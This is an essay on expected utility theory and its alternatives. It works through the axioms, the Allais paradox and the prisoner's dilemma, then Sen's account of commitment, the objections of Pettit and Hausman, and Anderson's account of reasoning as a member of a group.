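# Decision procedures based on agency and commitments rather than the maximisation of a single objective

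## What maximising expected utility requires, and three ways of departing from it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires affect what she does, and how they should. ("Agent" means anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.) The dominant theory, in economics and in much of philosophy, holds that a rational agent ranks her options by one quantity, expected utility, and takes an option that scores highest. Its critics describe people who seem to choose sensibly in some other way, by honouring a commitment, doing their part in what a group is doing, showing someone respect, sticking to a plan, or picking between two careers that they cannot rank. It is hard to tell whether such people really depart from expected utility theory, because the theory is flexible enough that its defenders can redescribe many apparent exceptions as maximising.

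Expected utility theory has a descriptive version, about how people choose, and a normative version, about how they should choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the descriptive version predicts people's decisions badly in many real-life situations, but this does not settle whether people should choose as the normative version says. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to conform to the normative version, and challenges that expectation.

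### Preference, utility and expected utility

The basic notion is preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when she takes A to be at least as desirable as B. She strictly prefers A to B when she weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A. She is indifferent between them when she weakly prefers each to the other.

Many economists have equated preference with choice, so that whatever a person chooses counts as what she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On the first view, nobody can knowingly choose against her own preferences, so any theory on which people sometimes do is false by definition.

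A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters when she knows what each option will bring, but under uncertainty the sizes of the gaps between them matter too. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to measure these gaps. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We then offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, just as the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

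The expected utility of an option is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes and p(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. Take a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps her dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5 to her. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not.

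- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it. Suppose her order of preference stays the same but the spacing changes, with 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

### The axioms

All this assumes that a weighted average is the right way to value a gamble. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a deeper argument. They started from the agent's preferences over lotteries and set out four conditions those preferences would have to meet for the agent to value gambles this way.

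*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so she cannot lack a view. This is plausible for investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires ranking every such pair. The usual weaker requirement, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent with gaps in her ranking should be able to fill them without violating the other conditions.

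*Transitivity* requires that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. The best-known argument for it is that an agent with cyclical preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns her to the option she started with.

*Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. So no outcome can be so terrible that she would refuse every chance of it, however tiny, in return for a modest gain. People would accept a tiny chance of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note, although they tend to balk at the idea of risking death for $10.

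*Independence* says that if she weakly prefers A to B, she still does when both are mixed with a third lottery C in the same proportion. What two gambles have in common should not affect how she compares them. The economist Maurice Allais presented the standard challenge to this axiom in 1953. In one version, someone draws a ticket at random from a hundred, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
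|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, since L2 guarantees $2,400, and also prefer L3 to L4, since they may well win nothing either way and would rather try for the larger prize. No utilities fit both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

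In most decisions, unlike in lotteries, the agent isn't given the probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit, for example, has to judge the weather for herself. In a 1954 book, Leonard Savage therefore defined preferences over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts lead to the same outcome unless some event E occurs, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their outcomes if E occurs. Replacing the shared outcome with a different shared outcome should not change that preference. In the table, L1 and L2 both have $2,400 in the last column. Replacing that with $0 turns them into L3 and L4, so the common pattern of preference violates Savage's principle as well.

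### What the representation theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Savage's theorem derives a probability function as well as a utility function from preferences over acts that satisfy his axioms. For example, if someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, we can infer that she thinks heads more likely. To derive both functions, Savage requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an absurd "act" that gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

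Each theorem establishes an as-if representation, a set of numbers that reproduces the agent's preferences, but neither shows that she calculates anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that Savage's derived probabilities and utilities need not be her actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might match her psychology better. The same note adds that the best explanation of preferences that fit the axioms is probably that the numbers track something real in her. Theorists have long disagreed about this, and some regard utility as only a convenient notation.

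The theorems also have nothing to do with selfishness, because the axioms constrain the pattern of a person's preferences and place almost no limits on their content. A father who would rather die than let his child die can satisfy every axiom, and so can someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners.

This tolerance creates a difficulty whenever someone proposes an alternative. A defender of the theory can say that the $0 in L1 is really "$0 and the regret of having passed up a certain $2,400", a different outcome from the $0 in L3. The Allais preferences then no longer conflict with independence. But a theorist who can redescribe outcomes freely can reconcile any behaviour with the theory. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes in a footnote that for any policy one can construct some objective that the policy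 optimises. If that were all maximisation meant, nobody could fail at it, and it would be useless as advice. One response is to limit which differences between outcomes may count, so that a preference has to rest on a distinction a person could reasonably care about. Another is to stop treating the theory as a standard that people can fail to meet and use it to organise what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. The first response seems better for comparing theories of rational choice, though it requires a judgement about what is reasonable that the axioms do not supply.

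### The prisoner's dilemma

In this example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person cooperates, defecting gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting gives 1 instead of 0. Let q be the probability that the other cooperates, and assume that one's own choice is no evidence about it. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of q. Two people who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each from mutual cooperation.

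Whether a maximiser defects depends on what the numbers measure. If they are utilities that already include everything each player cares about, she defects. If they are money, or each person's own well-being, she might well cooperate, because she may care about other things.

### Three departures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility, sorts the challenges by whether they reject the utility function, the probability function, or the rule that values a gamble at its average utility. For theories based on commitments, group membership and the like, it is more useful to ask whether they depart from maximisation in what the agent values, how her ranking is structured, or how she gets from the ranking to a choice.

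Changing what is valued is the mildest departure. Suppose the payoffs in the game are money and a player cares about the total. Cooperating then yields 6 if the other player cooperates and 4 if the other defects, while defecting yields 4 and 2, so she cooperates. She is still maximising expected utility, but with different utilities. These utilities can also reflect more than consequences in the ordinary sense, because the description of every outcome of an act can include the fact that the act involved lying or breaking a promise. The claim that people care about more than their own welfare is therefore consistent with expected utility theory.

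A more fundamental departure changes the structure of the ranking. Suppose a player cares about her own payoff and about the total, but has no rate at which she would exchange one for the other. If the other person cooperates, cooperating gives her 3 out of a total of 6, and defecting gives her 4 out of a total of 4. Each option is better in one respect, and she may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a tiny improvement to one option would make her prefer it, but she might still be unable to rank the two if cooperating gave her 3.1. Similarly, someone who cannot rank a career in the military against one in the priesthood may find that a slightly higher army salary does not help. Such preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them. An absolute prohibition changes the structure in another way. An agent who will not accept any risk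 of killing an innocent person, whatever the gain, violates continuity, and no ordinary scale of real numbers can represent her ranking.

Another departure keeps the ranking but changes how the agent chooses from it. A player might rank the four outcomes by her own payoff, know that defecting pays her 1 more, and still cooperate because she promised to or because cooperating is her part in the combination that is best for the two of them. This is the most radical departure and the hardest to defend against being redescribed as maximisation. Suppose an observer adds 2 to her payoff whenever she keeps her promise. Cooperating now scores 5 against 4 for defecting if the other player cooperates, and 2 against 1 if the other player defects, so she becomes an ordinary maximiser with a taste for promise-keeping. Her choice in this one game fits both accounts. To tell them apart, we would need her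 choices in other situations, or some reason to think that she doesn't treat keeping her promise as just one more thing she wants.

A theory can reject an axiom and still be a maximising theory. Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational, gives up independence so that an agent can put extra weight on how badly things might go, but it still assigns every option one number and recommends the highest. In the second version of the umbrella case, leaving the umbrella guarantees at least 2 and offers a 0.4 chance of 6 more. An agent who squares the probability of doing better values leaving it at 2 + 0.16 × 6 = 2.96. She gets 4 from taking the umbrella, so she takes it, while an expected-utility maximiser would leave it.

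### Procedures and standards

A decision procedure is a way of deciding what to do, whereas a standard is a criterion for which acts are right or rational, however the agent arrived at them. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics had objected that applying this view to concrete situations leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replied that such objections apply to a decision procedure, not to an account of what makes acts right.

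A maximiser can therefore have good reasons not to make decisions by maximising. Calculation takes time, people bias their estimates in their own favour, and others find it easier to rely on someone who keeps to known rules. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a sophisticated consequentialist, who aims to lead a life that in fact has the best results and is not committed to any one way of deciding.

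Finding the best of a million policies by brute force means checking all of them. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, an agent instead looked at policies in random order and stopped at the first that passed a test of being good enough. Longer searches found better policies, but with diminishing returns. Although the agent never ranks all its options, its procedure is still based on maximisation, since Ortega and colleagues derive it from an objective that balances utility against the amount of information processing it requires.

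The hard cases arise when an agent can see that her decision procedure and the standard of rightness recommend different acts. Hooker warns that it can be problematic to prescribe rules for deciding and then deny them any part in what makes an act right. Suppose Ruth and Clara both keep their promises without deliberating. One day each becomes certain that breaking a particular promise would do more good than keeping it, even after counting the lost trust and the damage to a useful habit. Ruth breaks her promise, because she followed the rule only as a means to doing good, while Clara keeps hers. Ruth has been a maximiser all along, whereas Clara either values keeping the promise for its own sake or is choosing in a way that the maximising standard does not describe.

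## Sen on agency, well-being and commitment

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who won the Nobel prize for economics in 1998, thinks economists have trouble explaining people like Clara, who keeps her promise although she is certain that breaking it would do more good. Since the 1970s he has argued that people pursue many things besides their own good, which is compatible with maximising. He has also argued that people sometimes act on goals that are not their own, or keep to rules that are not goals at all. If he is right, some people choose without maximising. Most of the philosophical objections have been to this bolder claim.

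### Well-being and agency

In lectures he gave in 1984 and published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), Sen proposed viewing a person from two perspectives. Her well-being is how well her own life goes. Her agency is her pursuit of whatever goals and values she has reason to adopt, including ones that do not improve her own life. Sen held that neither perspective can subsume the other. In *Commitment as Motivation*, the philosopher Ann Cudd quotes his remark that fulfilling an obligation may well reduce a person's well-being. He added that even when it raises her well-being, the importance of her agency is distinct from the importance of that effect.

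Sen also distinguished what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* sets out the resulting grid, which gives four things to assess:

- *Well-being achievement*: how well her life actually goes.
- *Well-being freedom*: how well her life could go, given the options open to her.
- *Agency achievement*: how far she realises her goals and values, whatever they are.
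- *Agency freedom*: her power to realise them.

Sen points out in *The Standard of Living* that a person can have a good deal of freedom and achieve little. She can also lose freedom without achieving less. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) imagines a shopper who loses access to every bundle of goods she could afford except the one she would have bought anyway. Standard economic theory treats her as being as well off as before. Sen replies that even if this were true of her interests, it would not show that she is as free as before.

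Agency freedom and well-being can move in opposite directions, as an invented case shows. Marta lives beside a harbour and owns a boat. One night a yacht capsizes, and only she is close enough to reach its crew. If her radio is broken, she hears nothing and spends a pleasant evening by the fire, which we can score as 8 for her well-being. If the radio works, she hears the distress call and can either go out, which means hours of cold and danger and scores 3, or stay at home, which means a guilty evening and scores 5. She cares more about the crew than about her evening, so she goes out and saves them.

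| | Radio broken | Radio working |
|---|---|---|
| Agency freedom | She cannot help the crew | She can save the crew |
| Agency achievement | The crew drown | The crew live |
| Well-being freedom (best evening open to her) | 8 | 5 |
| Well-being achievement | 8 | 3 |

The working radio gives Marta more power to bring about what she values, but she ends up 5 points worse off. Even her best possible evening is worse, because she can no longer stay at home unaware of the distress call. Still, she would hardly wish that the radio had been broken. Scoring her freedom by her best option is a simplification, however, as the example of the shopper shows. If a law obliged Marta to answer distress calls, she would do what she does now, with the same results for herself and the crew, but she would have lost the freedom to refuse.

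None of this gives Marta a new way of deciding. Suppose she values the crew's survival at 20 and adds that to the value of her own well-being. Going out scores 23 and staying at home scores 5, so she goes. She is still maximising expected utility, but her utilities cover more than her own well-being. She could include the value of having options as well.

The distinction is more useful to people who want to assess Marta's situation. An economist who inferred from her choice that going out was better for her would be wrong by 2 points. A government that wanted to improve her life would have to decide whether to increase her well-being or help her do what she cares about. In the standard economic model, as Cudd notes, well-being counts only to the extent that it enters a person's own ranking, so any part of it that she ignores plays no part in explaining what she does.

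### Sympathy and commitment

To develop a new decision procedure, Sen needed a claim about how people get from their goals to their choices. He took the first steps in *Rational Fools* (1977), a critique of the psychology that economists attribute to people. There he challenged the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 principle that every agent acts only from self-interest. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought a choice could instead be a compromise among several considerations, including the person's own welfare.

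Sen distinguished two ways a person might take account of others. Sympathy is concern for others that works through its effect on one's own welfare. If Marta goes out to rescue the crew because she wants to spare herself the anguish of their drowning, she acts from sympathy. Commitment breaks the link between choice and welfare. In the simplest case, a person chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another option would. Sen also allowed for commitments that involve no sacrifice. Someone may do what is best for her without doing it for that reason. She acts from commitment if she would have done the same had it stopped being best for her.

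Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with a story about two boys, here called Adam and Ben, who find a large apple and a small one. Adam tells Ben to choose, and Ben takes the large apple. Adam complains that this is unfair. Ben asks which apple Adam would have taken, and Adam says the small one. Ben replies that Adam has nothing to complain about, since he has the small one. If Adam would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because Ben's pleasure pleases him, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of a commitment to good manners, even though it would have left him worse off.

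Mark Peacock, in the *Introduction* to his book on Sen, finds that this example leaves much unclear. Adam might have enjoyed being generous, for example, and he can't enjoy that if Ben helps himself. He could then be annoyed even if he cared only about his own pleasure.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes contemplative sympathy, which is a feeling, from active sympathy, which moves a person to do something. The difference matters because a person upset by another's suffering may help without trying to relieve her own distress. Suppose Marta could take a pill that would make her forget the distress call. If she only wants to end her anguish, taking the pill is better than going out in the boat. If she refuses the pill and goes out, she gives up an option that would have left her better off, so by Sen's test she acts from commitment, even though she might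 never have cared about the crew without the feeling.

Peacock observes that commitment interested Sen more than sympathy because it poses a greater threat to the orthodox theory. An economist can account for sympathy by letting other people's welfare affect a person's own. Much ordinary behaviour that involves commitment is harder to treat this way. Cudd's list of Sen's examples includes voting, telling the truth, contributing to public goods and looking after someone else's interests as a trustee. Commitment can also lead people to make sacrifices for their class, community or profession, and the cause may be a bad one.

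In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani argues that people often do something because they think they ought to, whatever satisfaction it brings. An economist might object that commitment is still a matter of welfare, since people feel satisfied when they honour their commitments and dissatisfied when they don't. Osmani accepts that people have these feelings but thinks they are often not why people act. Sen makes a related point in *The Standard of Living*, where he says that it makes sense to say I desire something because I value it, but odd to say I value it because I desire it. Similarly, Marta would feel no satisfaction at having done her duty unless she already thought the duty mattered.

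### Rankings of rankings

People can also see merit in motives that they do not have. To represent this, Sen returned to the prisoner's dilemma, which he had discussed in a 1974 essay. Cudd describes three rankings that Sen compared. The table shows them from one player's point of view, with one possible version of the other-regarding ranking.

| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
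| Prisoner's dilemma | Only I defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Assurance | Both cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect |

Someone with the assurance ranking cooperates if she is confident that the other player will, and defects if she expects him to defect. Someone with the other-regarding ranking always cooperates. Two people whose own welfare follows the prisoner's dilemma ranking, with the payoffs given earlier, get 1 each if they both act on that ranking. They get 3 each if both act as though they had the other-regarding ranking, or as though they had the assurance ranking and trusted each other to cooperate.

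*Rational Fools* generalises the idea. Let X be the set of possible combinations of actions and Y the set of all rankings of X. A meta-ranking is a ranking of Y. To use one, a person would list the rankings she might act on, order them by some standard such as morality, and try to act on the highest. Sen called this a structure and not a theory, because it leaves open which standard to use. He wanted to be able to describe a person whose interests, moral views and actual choices rank actions differently. The rational fool of his title, whom he thought "close to being a social moron", has a single ranking for every purpose.

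A person who acts on a meta-ranking can still be maximising. Osmani describes a meta-ranking as a preference over preferences, and regards acting on it as a more rational way to maximise than acting on whatever preferences one happens to have. For example, a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes, and who chooses by the ranking she would like to have, still ranks her options and takes the top one.

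Cudd finds the more radical possibility in Sen's remark that a meta-ranking can help us assess either having certain preferences or acting as if we had them. If Marta reflects on her preferences and comes to have better ones, she becomes a maximiser with new goals. But if she keeps her old preferences and acts as if she had better ones, her choices fit a ranking that is not hers. An observer could still describe her as maximising, but only as if that ranking were her own.

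It is less clear why anyone should act this way. Cudd argues that people in a prisoner's dilemma do better by their own ranking if they act on the group's preferences. This is true if both do so, but it does not follow that either has a reason to do so alone. Defecting still gives each player 1 more, whatever the other does, while the other's cooperation is worth 3. Acting as if one had other-regarding preferences therefore benefits a player only if it raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 1/3. It might do so among friends who can read each other's characters. It cannot do so in a single game against a stranger who sees nothing before he chooses, so a player in that game would need another reason to adopt the group's point of view.

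### Three assumptions about self-interest

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated three assumptions that economists often make together. As Osmani explains them, they are:

- *Self-centred welfare*: nothing affects a person's welfare except what she herself consumes and how her own life goes in other respects.
- *Self-welfare goal*: she aims only to make her own welfare as great as possible. (Under uncertainty, she maximises its expected value.)
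- *Self-goal choice*: only the pursuit of her own goals guides her choices.

These assumptions concern what makes a person's life go well, what she aims at, and how she chooses, so she could violate any one of them and satisfy the others. Osmani credits the economist Gary Becker with showing how a rational agent's welfare can depend on other people's, but notes that Becker's approach keeps the assumptions about goals and choice.

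Marta might answer the distress call for any of several reasons, and the table shows which assumptions each reason would violate. In the last row, a second boat is on its way and will certainly save the crew, but the local lifeboat station asks every volunteer on call to turn out anyway.

| Why Marta goes out | Self-centred welfare | Self-welfare goal | Self-goal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yacht's owner will pay her well | Holds | Holds | Holds |
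| She would be so wretched if the crew drowned that going out is best for her | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| She wants the crew to live and accepts being worse off | Can hold | Fails | Holds |
| She would rather stay at home by every goal she has, but the station has asked | Can hold | Can hold | Fails |

Sympathy violates only self-centred welfare, while commitment violates at least one of the other two. Osmani uses "commitment" only where self-goal choice is violated, but by the test in *Rational Fools*, Marta also acts from commitment when she accepts being worse off for the crew's sake.

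The last row is hard to fill because Marta's reason for going out cannot be to protect her reputation, to please her friends at the station, or to help keep the lifeboat service in good order, since all of these are goals. Cudd quotes Sen's view that broadening a person's goals cannot capture this kind of commitment. Sen thought it called for norms of behaviour that systematically depart from the pursuit of goals, and he connected those norms with the sense of identity people get from belonging to a community.

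Only the case in the last row is a problem for the maximising account. If Marta's commitments shape what she wants and she then pursues it, an economist can write down an objective that includes those commitments.

### Pettit's objection

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2005) argued that nobody could deliberately do what the last row describes. He distinguished two kinds of commitment. A goal-modifying commitment changes a person's own goals in response to the goals of others. A goal-displacing commitment makes someone else's goals, or a group's, determine her choice in place of her own. Pettit objected only to the second kind, and his argument runs roughly as follows.

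1. To act intentionally is to act in order to bring something about.
2. Whatever an agent acts in order to bring about is one of her goals.
3. So every intentional act serves some goal of the agent's.
4. An act from a goal-displacing commitment would serve no goal of the agent's.
5. So no intentional act comes from a goal-displacing commitment.

When Marta unties her boat, she means to untie it, and she means to set off because the station asked. Pettit would say that she has made the station's goal her own, at least for the night. Cudd agrees that a person who acted towards no goal of her own would be in some way robotic or slavish. She presents the problem for Sen as a dilemma. If the commitment comes from outside the person, her action does not express her agency. If it comes from within, it has become her goal and has displaced nothing.

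Whether step 2 is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is anything an act aims at, step 2 is true by definition, and Marta acquires the goal of turning out as soon as she decides to do so. But then her decision produces the goal, so the goal cannot explain how she reached the decision. Someone who decides by maximising starts with a ranking and derives her choice from it, and Pettit's argument does not show that Marta did this. If a goal is instead something a person already wanted or valued, step 2 is a substantive but doubtful claim, because people often do as someone asks without sharing the purpose of the request.

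Sen can also reject self-goal choice without defending acts of the sort described in step 4. The assumption is that *only* the pursuit of a person's own goals guides her choices, so she can violate it even while serving one of those goals. For example, a woman driving to work might stop to let another driver out of a side road. She has no particular wish that he should reach his destination, and wouldn't go a minute out of her way to help him. She is still pursuing her own goal of getting to work, but not as hard as she could, because other people have goals too.

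### Hausman's broader notion of preference

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, made a different objection in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005). He thinks economists should use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of her options, all things considered. Promises, principles and loyalties are among the things she considers, so commitments affect her choices by affecting her preferences. If Marta turns out because the station asked, she prefers to turn out, all things considered, even if she would enjoy staying at home and thinks the trip pointless.

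This proposal has a practical advantage. Economists explain choices by combining what people believe with what they prefer. If commitments could bypass preferences, an economist who knew all of Marta's beliefs and preferences would still need another theory to predict when she would act on a commitment instead. Hausman's usage also gives Sen much of what he wanted in 1977, because if preferences reflect everything a person cares about, the fact that she preferred an option doesn't show that it was better for her.

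But an overall ranking of this kind is the result of deliberation, and it may reveal little about how the person reached it. Suppose the original distress call might be a hoax, and let p be the probability that it is genuine. A volunteer who weighs the crew's lives at 20 against her own well-being compares 3 + 20p for going out with 5 for staying, so she goes only if p is above 0.1. Another volunteer thinks she should go simply because she is on call. If p is 0.5, both go out, and both prefer to do so all things considered, but if p is 0.05, only the second goes.

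As with promise-keeping in the prisoner's dilemma, an observer can still match her choice by adding 2 to the score for going out whenever she is on call. Going out then scores 6 and staying in scores 5. If the evening at home were worth 8, the observer would have to add more. A large enough addition will reproduce her choices over any ordinary range of cases. Hausman's account can therefore fit what she does, but it does not follow that she ever asked how much her duty was worth.

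Hausman's proposal also requires an overall ranking for commitments to affect, and Sen has doubted that there is one. In a 1986 essay that Cudd discusses, he proposed a looser standard that he called correspondence-rationality. A person considers a menu of options, S, and puts the ones she decides on reflection not to choose into a rejection set, R(S). She is rational if her choice lies outside that set. Sen added that her reflection need not amount to maximising any particular thing, and that there might be no quantity that takes everything into account.

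This comes closer to a decision procedure of its own. Marta might reject staying at home because it would let the station down, and reject going out without a life jacket because it would be reckless. She can then take any remaining option without deciding how much recklessness would be as bad as a given amount of disloyalty. But the procedure is incomplete. Cudd notes that Sen did not specify which kinds of reflection count. A person with strict enough standards might also reject every option. Sen later gave self-imposed constraints a more exact formal treatment.

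### The replies of Sen and Cudd

Sen (2005) restated his position in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, published in the same volume of *Economics and Philosophy* as Pettit's and Hausman's articles. Becker had broadened the content of self-interest but still took rationality to be the exclusive pursuit of it. Sen argued that a person can have good reason to pursue objectives other than self-interest, however broadly we define it. He went further, claiming that she can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even if those goals already include concern for others. Living in a society gives her reasons to take account of other people's goals, and doing so may be part of thinking rationally.

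The driver at the side road fits this description. She gives weight to the other driver's goal by leaving room for it, without adopting it. Pettit could answer that leaving room for others is then one of her goals. But people usually look for ways to advance their goals, and she does not drive around looking for cars to let out. Nor would she force one driver to brake to reach a junction where she could let five others through. To fit her behaviour, the goal would have to be that she herself leaves room for this driver now. Expected utility theory allows for such a goal, but the goal adds little to the explanation because it only redescribes her act.

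Sen has not always insisted that such behaviour falls outside maximisation. Cudd reports that when the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson complained in 2001 that he had no account of why committed action is rational, he replied that she had misunderstood how far the maximising framework could reach. This is hard to reconcile with his 1986 view that reflective choice need not maximise anything. The two views are compatible if he meant in 2001 that a theorist can represent committed choices as maximising, and in 1986 that the person making them need not deliberate that way. Osmani quotes Sen's broad definition of rationality as subjecting one's actions, objectives, values and priorities to "reasoned scrutiny". Marta's commitment could survive such scrutiny, but the definition gives no reason to expect that it would.

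Cudd defends goal-displacing commitment by looking for a motive that explains what a person does without being one of her goals. She proposes tacit commitments, which are norms that regulate people's behaviour without their awareness. For example, people in Kansas wear formal suits on humid summer days of 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and many have never asked themselves why. Her main example is Anil, a student who chooses a mango to cook with. He is pursuing a goal if he wants to impress his girlfriend with authentic Indian food, but if he always cooks the food of his homeland and has never thought about it, he is following a norm that marks him as a member of a group.

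Anil's habit is a puzzle on the standard view of agency, because no goal of his seems to explain it. Cudd therefore proposes a wider view, on which being an agent means responding to norms. A person can do this by deciding what is worth pursuing or by following a norm without noticing it. This fits *Rational Fools*, where Sen allowed that commitment need not involve reasoning.

Cudd accepts that a tacit commitment lasts only until the person examines it. If Anil notices his habit and decides to keep it up, it becomes one of his goals, and his goals then explain his behaviour in the ordinary way. So tacit commitments may help social scientists explain behaviour, but nobody can use one to decide what to do. Once Marta asks herself whether she should turn out when the station calls, her commitment is no longer tacit. Cudd also holds that acting on a tacit commitment need not be rational. Her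 examples include racial prejudice and some oppressed people's acceptance of a low status.

Cudd concedes more than she needs to. She assumes that a norm becomes a goal when a person recognises and endorses it, but someone can endorse a limit on how they pursue their goals without making it their goal that people observe the limit. The driver may know that she lets people out of side roads, and think she is right to, and still only be limiting how she pursues her own goals.

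Sen's claim that commitment separates choice from welfare survives these objections, and neither Pettit nor Hausman rejects it. His claim that people act on goals that are not their own is much weaker. Pettit is right that anyone choosing deliberately must be aiming at something, and the people in Cudd's examples are not deliberating. The best case for a different procedure is the person who consciously limits how far she pursues her own goals for the sake of other people's. This case depends on how she reasons, because an observer can always represent her choices as maximisation by assigning enough value to staying within the limit. Sen also offers little guidance on where she should set the limit. Marta may think that a request from the station is reason enough to give up an evening by the fire, but she would need a further principle to decide whether it is reason enough to go out in a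 hurricane.

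## Acting as a member of a group

In *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), Elizabeth Anderson criticised Sen for not explaining why committed action is rational. Her own explanation was that a person can reason as a member of a group, asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Several economists had been developing the same idea, and have stated it precisely enough to test it and compare it with maximising expected utility.

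### Anderson's argument

One way to get people to cooperate is to make them care about each other. This works in the two-person prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cares about the total payoff cooperates. Anderson argued that it fails in large groups, because each person's act makes a negligible difference. Suppose a city asks its 10,000 households to save water during a drought. The reservoir will last if most of them do, but no single household will noticeably affect it. A resident who cares about her neighbours can still conclude that they will be no worse off if she waters her garden.

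However, tiny benefits to many people can add up. If saving water leaves a household worse off by 1 unit but benefits the city by 2 units in total, each household gains only 0.0002 units, but a resident who cares about everyone equally should still save. Altruism fails to give residents a reason to save only when the total effect of one household's saving is close to zero. That might happen if so many households are saving, or so few, that one more will almost certainly not affect whether the reservoir lasts.

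In Anderson's alternative, people who are deciding together what to do can accept only reasons that all of them could act on. "The others will save enough without me" fails this test, because if everyone acted on it, nobody would save. Similarly, two players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot each defect while the other cooperates. But they could both defect, so the test alone does not recommend cooperation. They also need a shared goal to see that both cooperating is better than both defecting.

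For Anderson, the principle that is rational for a person depends first on whom she identifies with, which Anderson called the priority of identity. A person who sees herself as an isolated individual can rationally maximise her own expected utility, but if she sees herself as part of a group, she should act on principles that it would be rational for the group to adopt.

### Whom to identify with

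In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police question two criminals separately. If the criminals identify with each other, neither talks. If one identifies with the public, he may well confess. So we can't use Anderson's theory to decide what a criminal should do until we know which group it is rational for him to identify with.

People belong to several groups that make competing demands on them. Pauer-Studer (2006) explains in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality* that Anderson thinks they therefore need to identify with a wider community that includes all these groups. The widest such community is humanity. Anderson concedes that she cannot prove that identifying with humanity is rationally necessary, but she defends it on pragmatic grounds: some problems can be solved only through global cooperation, and experience suggests that people who take this wider view notice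 solutions they would otherwise miss.

Anderson also thinks that identifying with a group can be a mistake. Many women have commitments as wives and mothers that oppress them, and thinking like an egoist might help them escape. But she doesn't recommend egoism as the answer. She wants women to be free to define themselves as members of several groups and to decide how much of their effort each deserves.

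The pragmatic argument faces the same problem it was supposed to solve. The 10,000 households would do better if they all identified with the city, but each might do slightly better still if it alone did not. The benefits therefore give a resident a reason to identify with the city only if she already cares about what is best for it.

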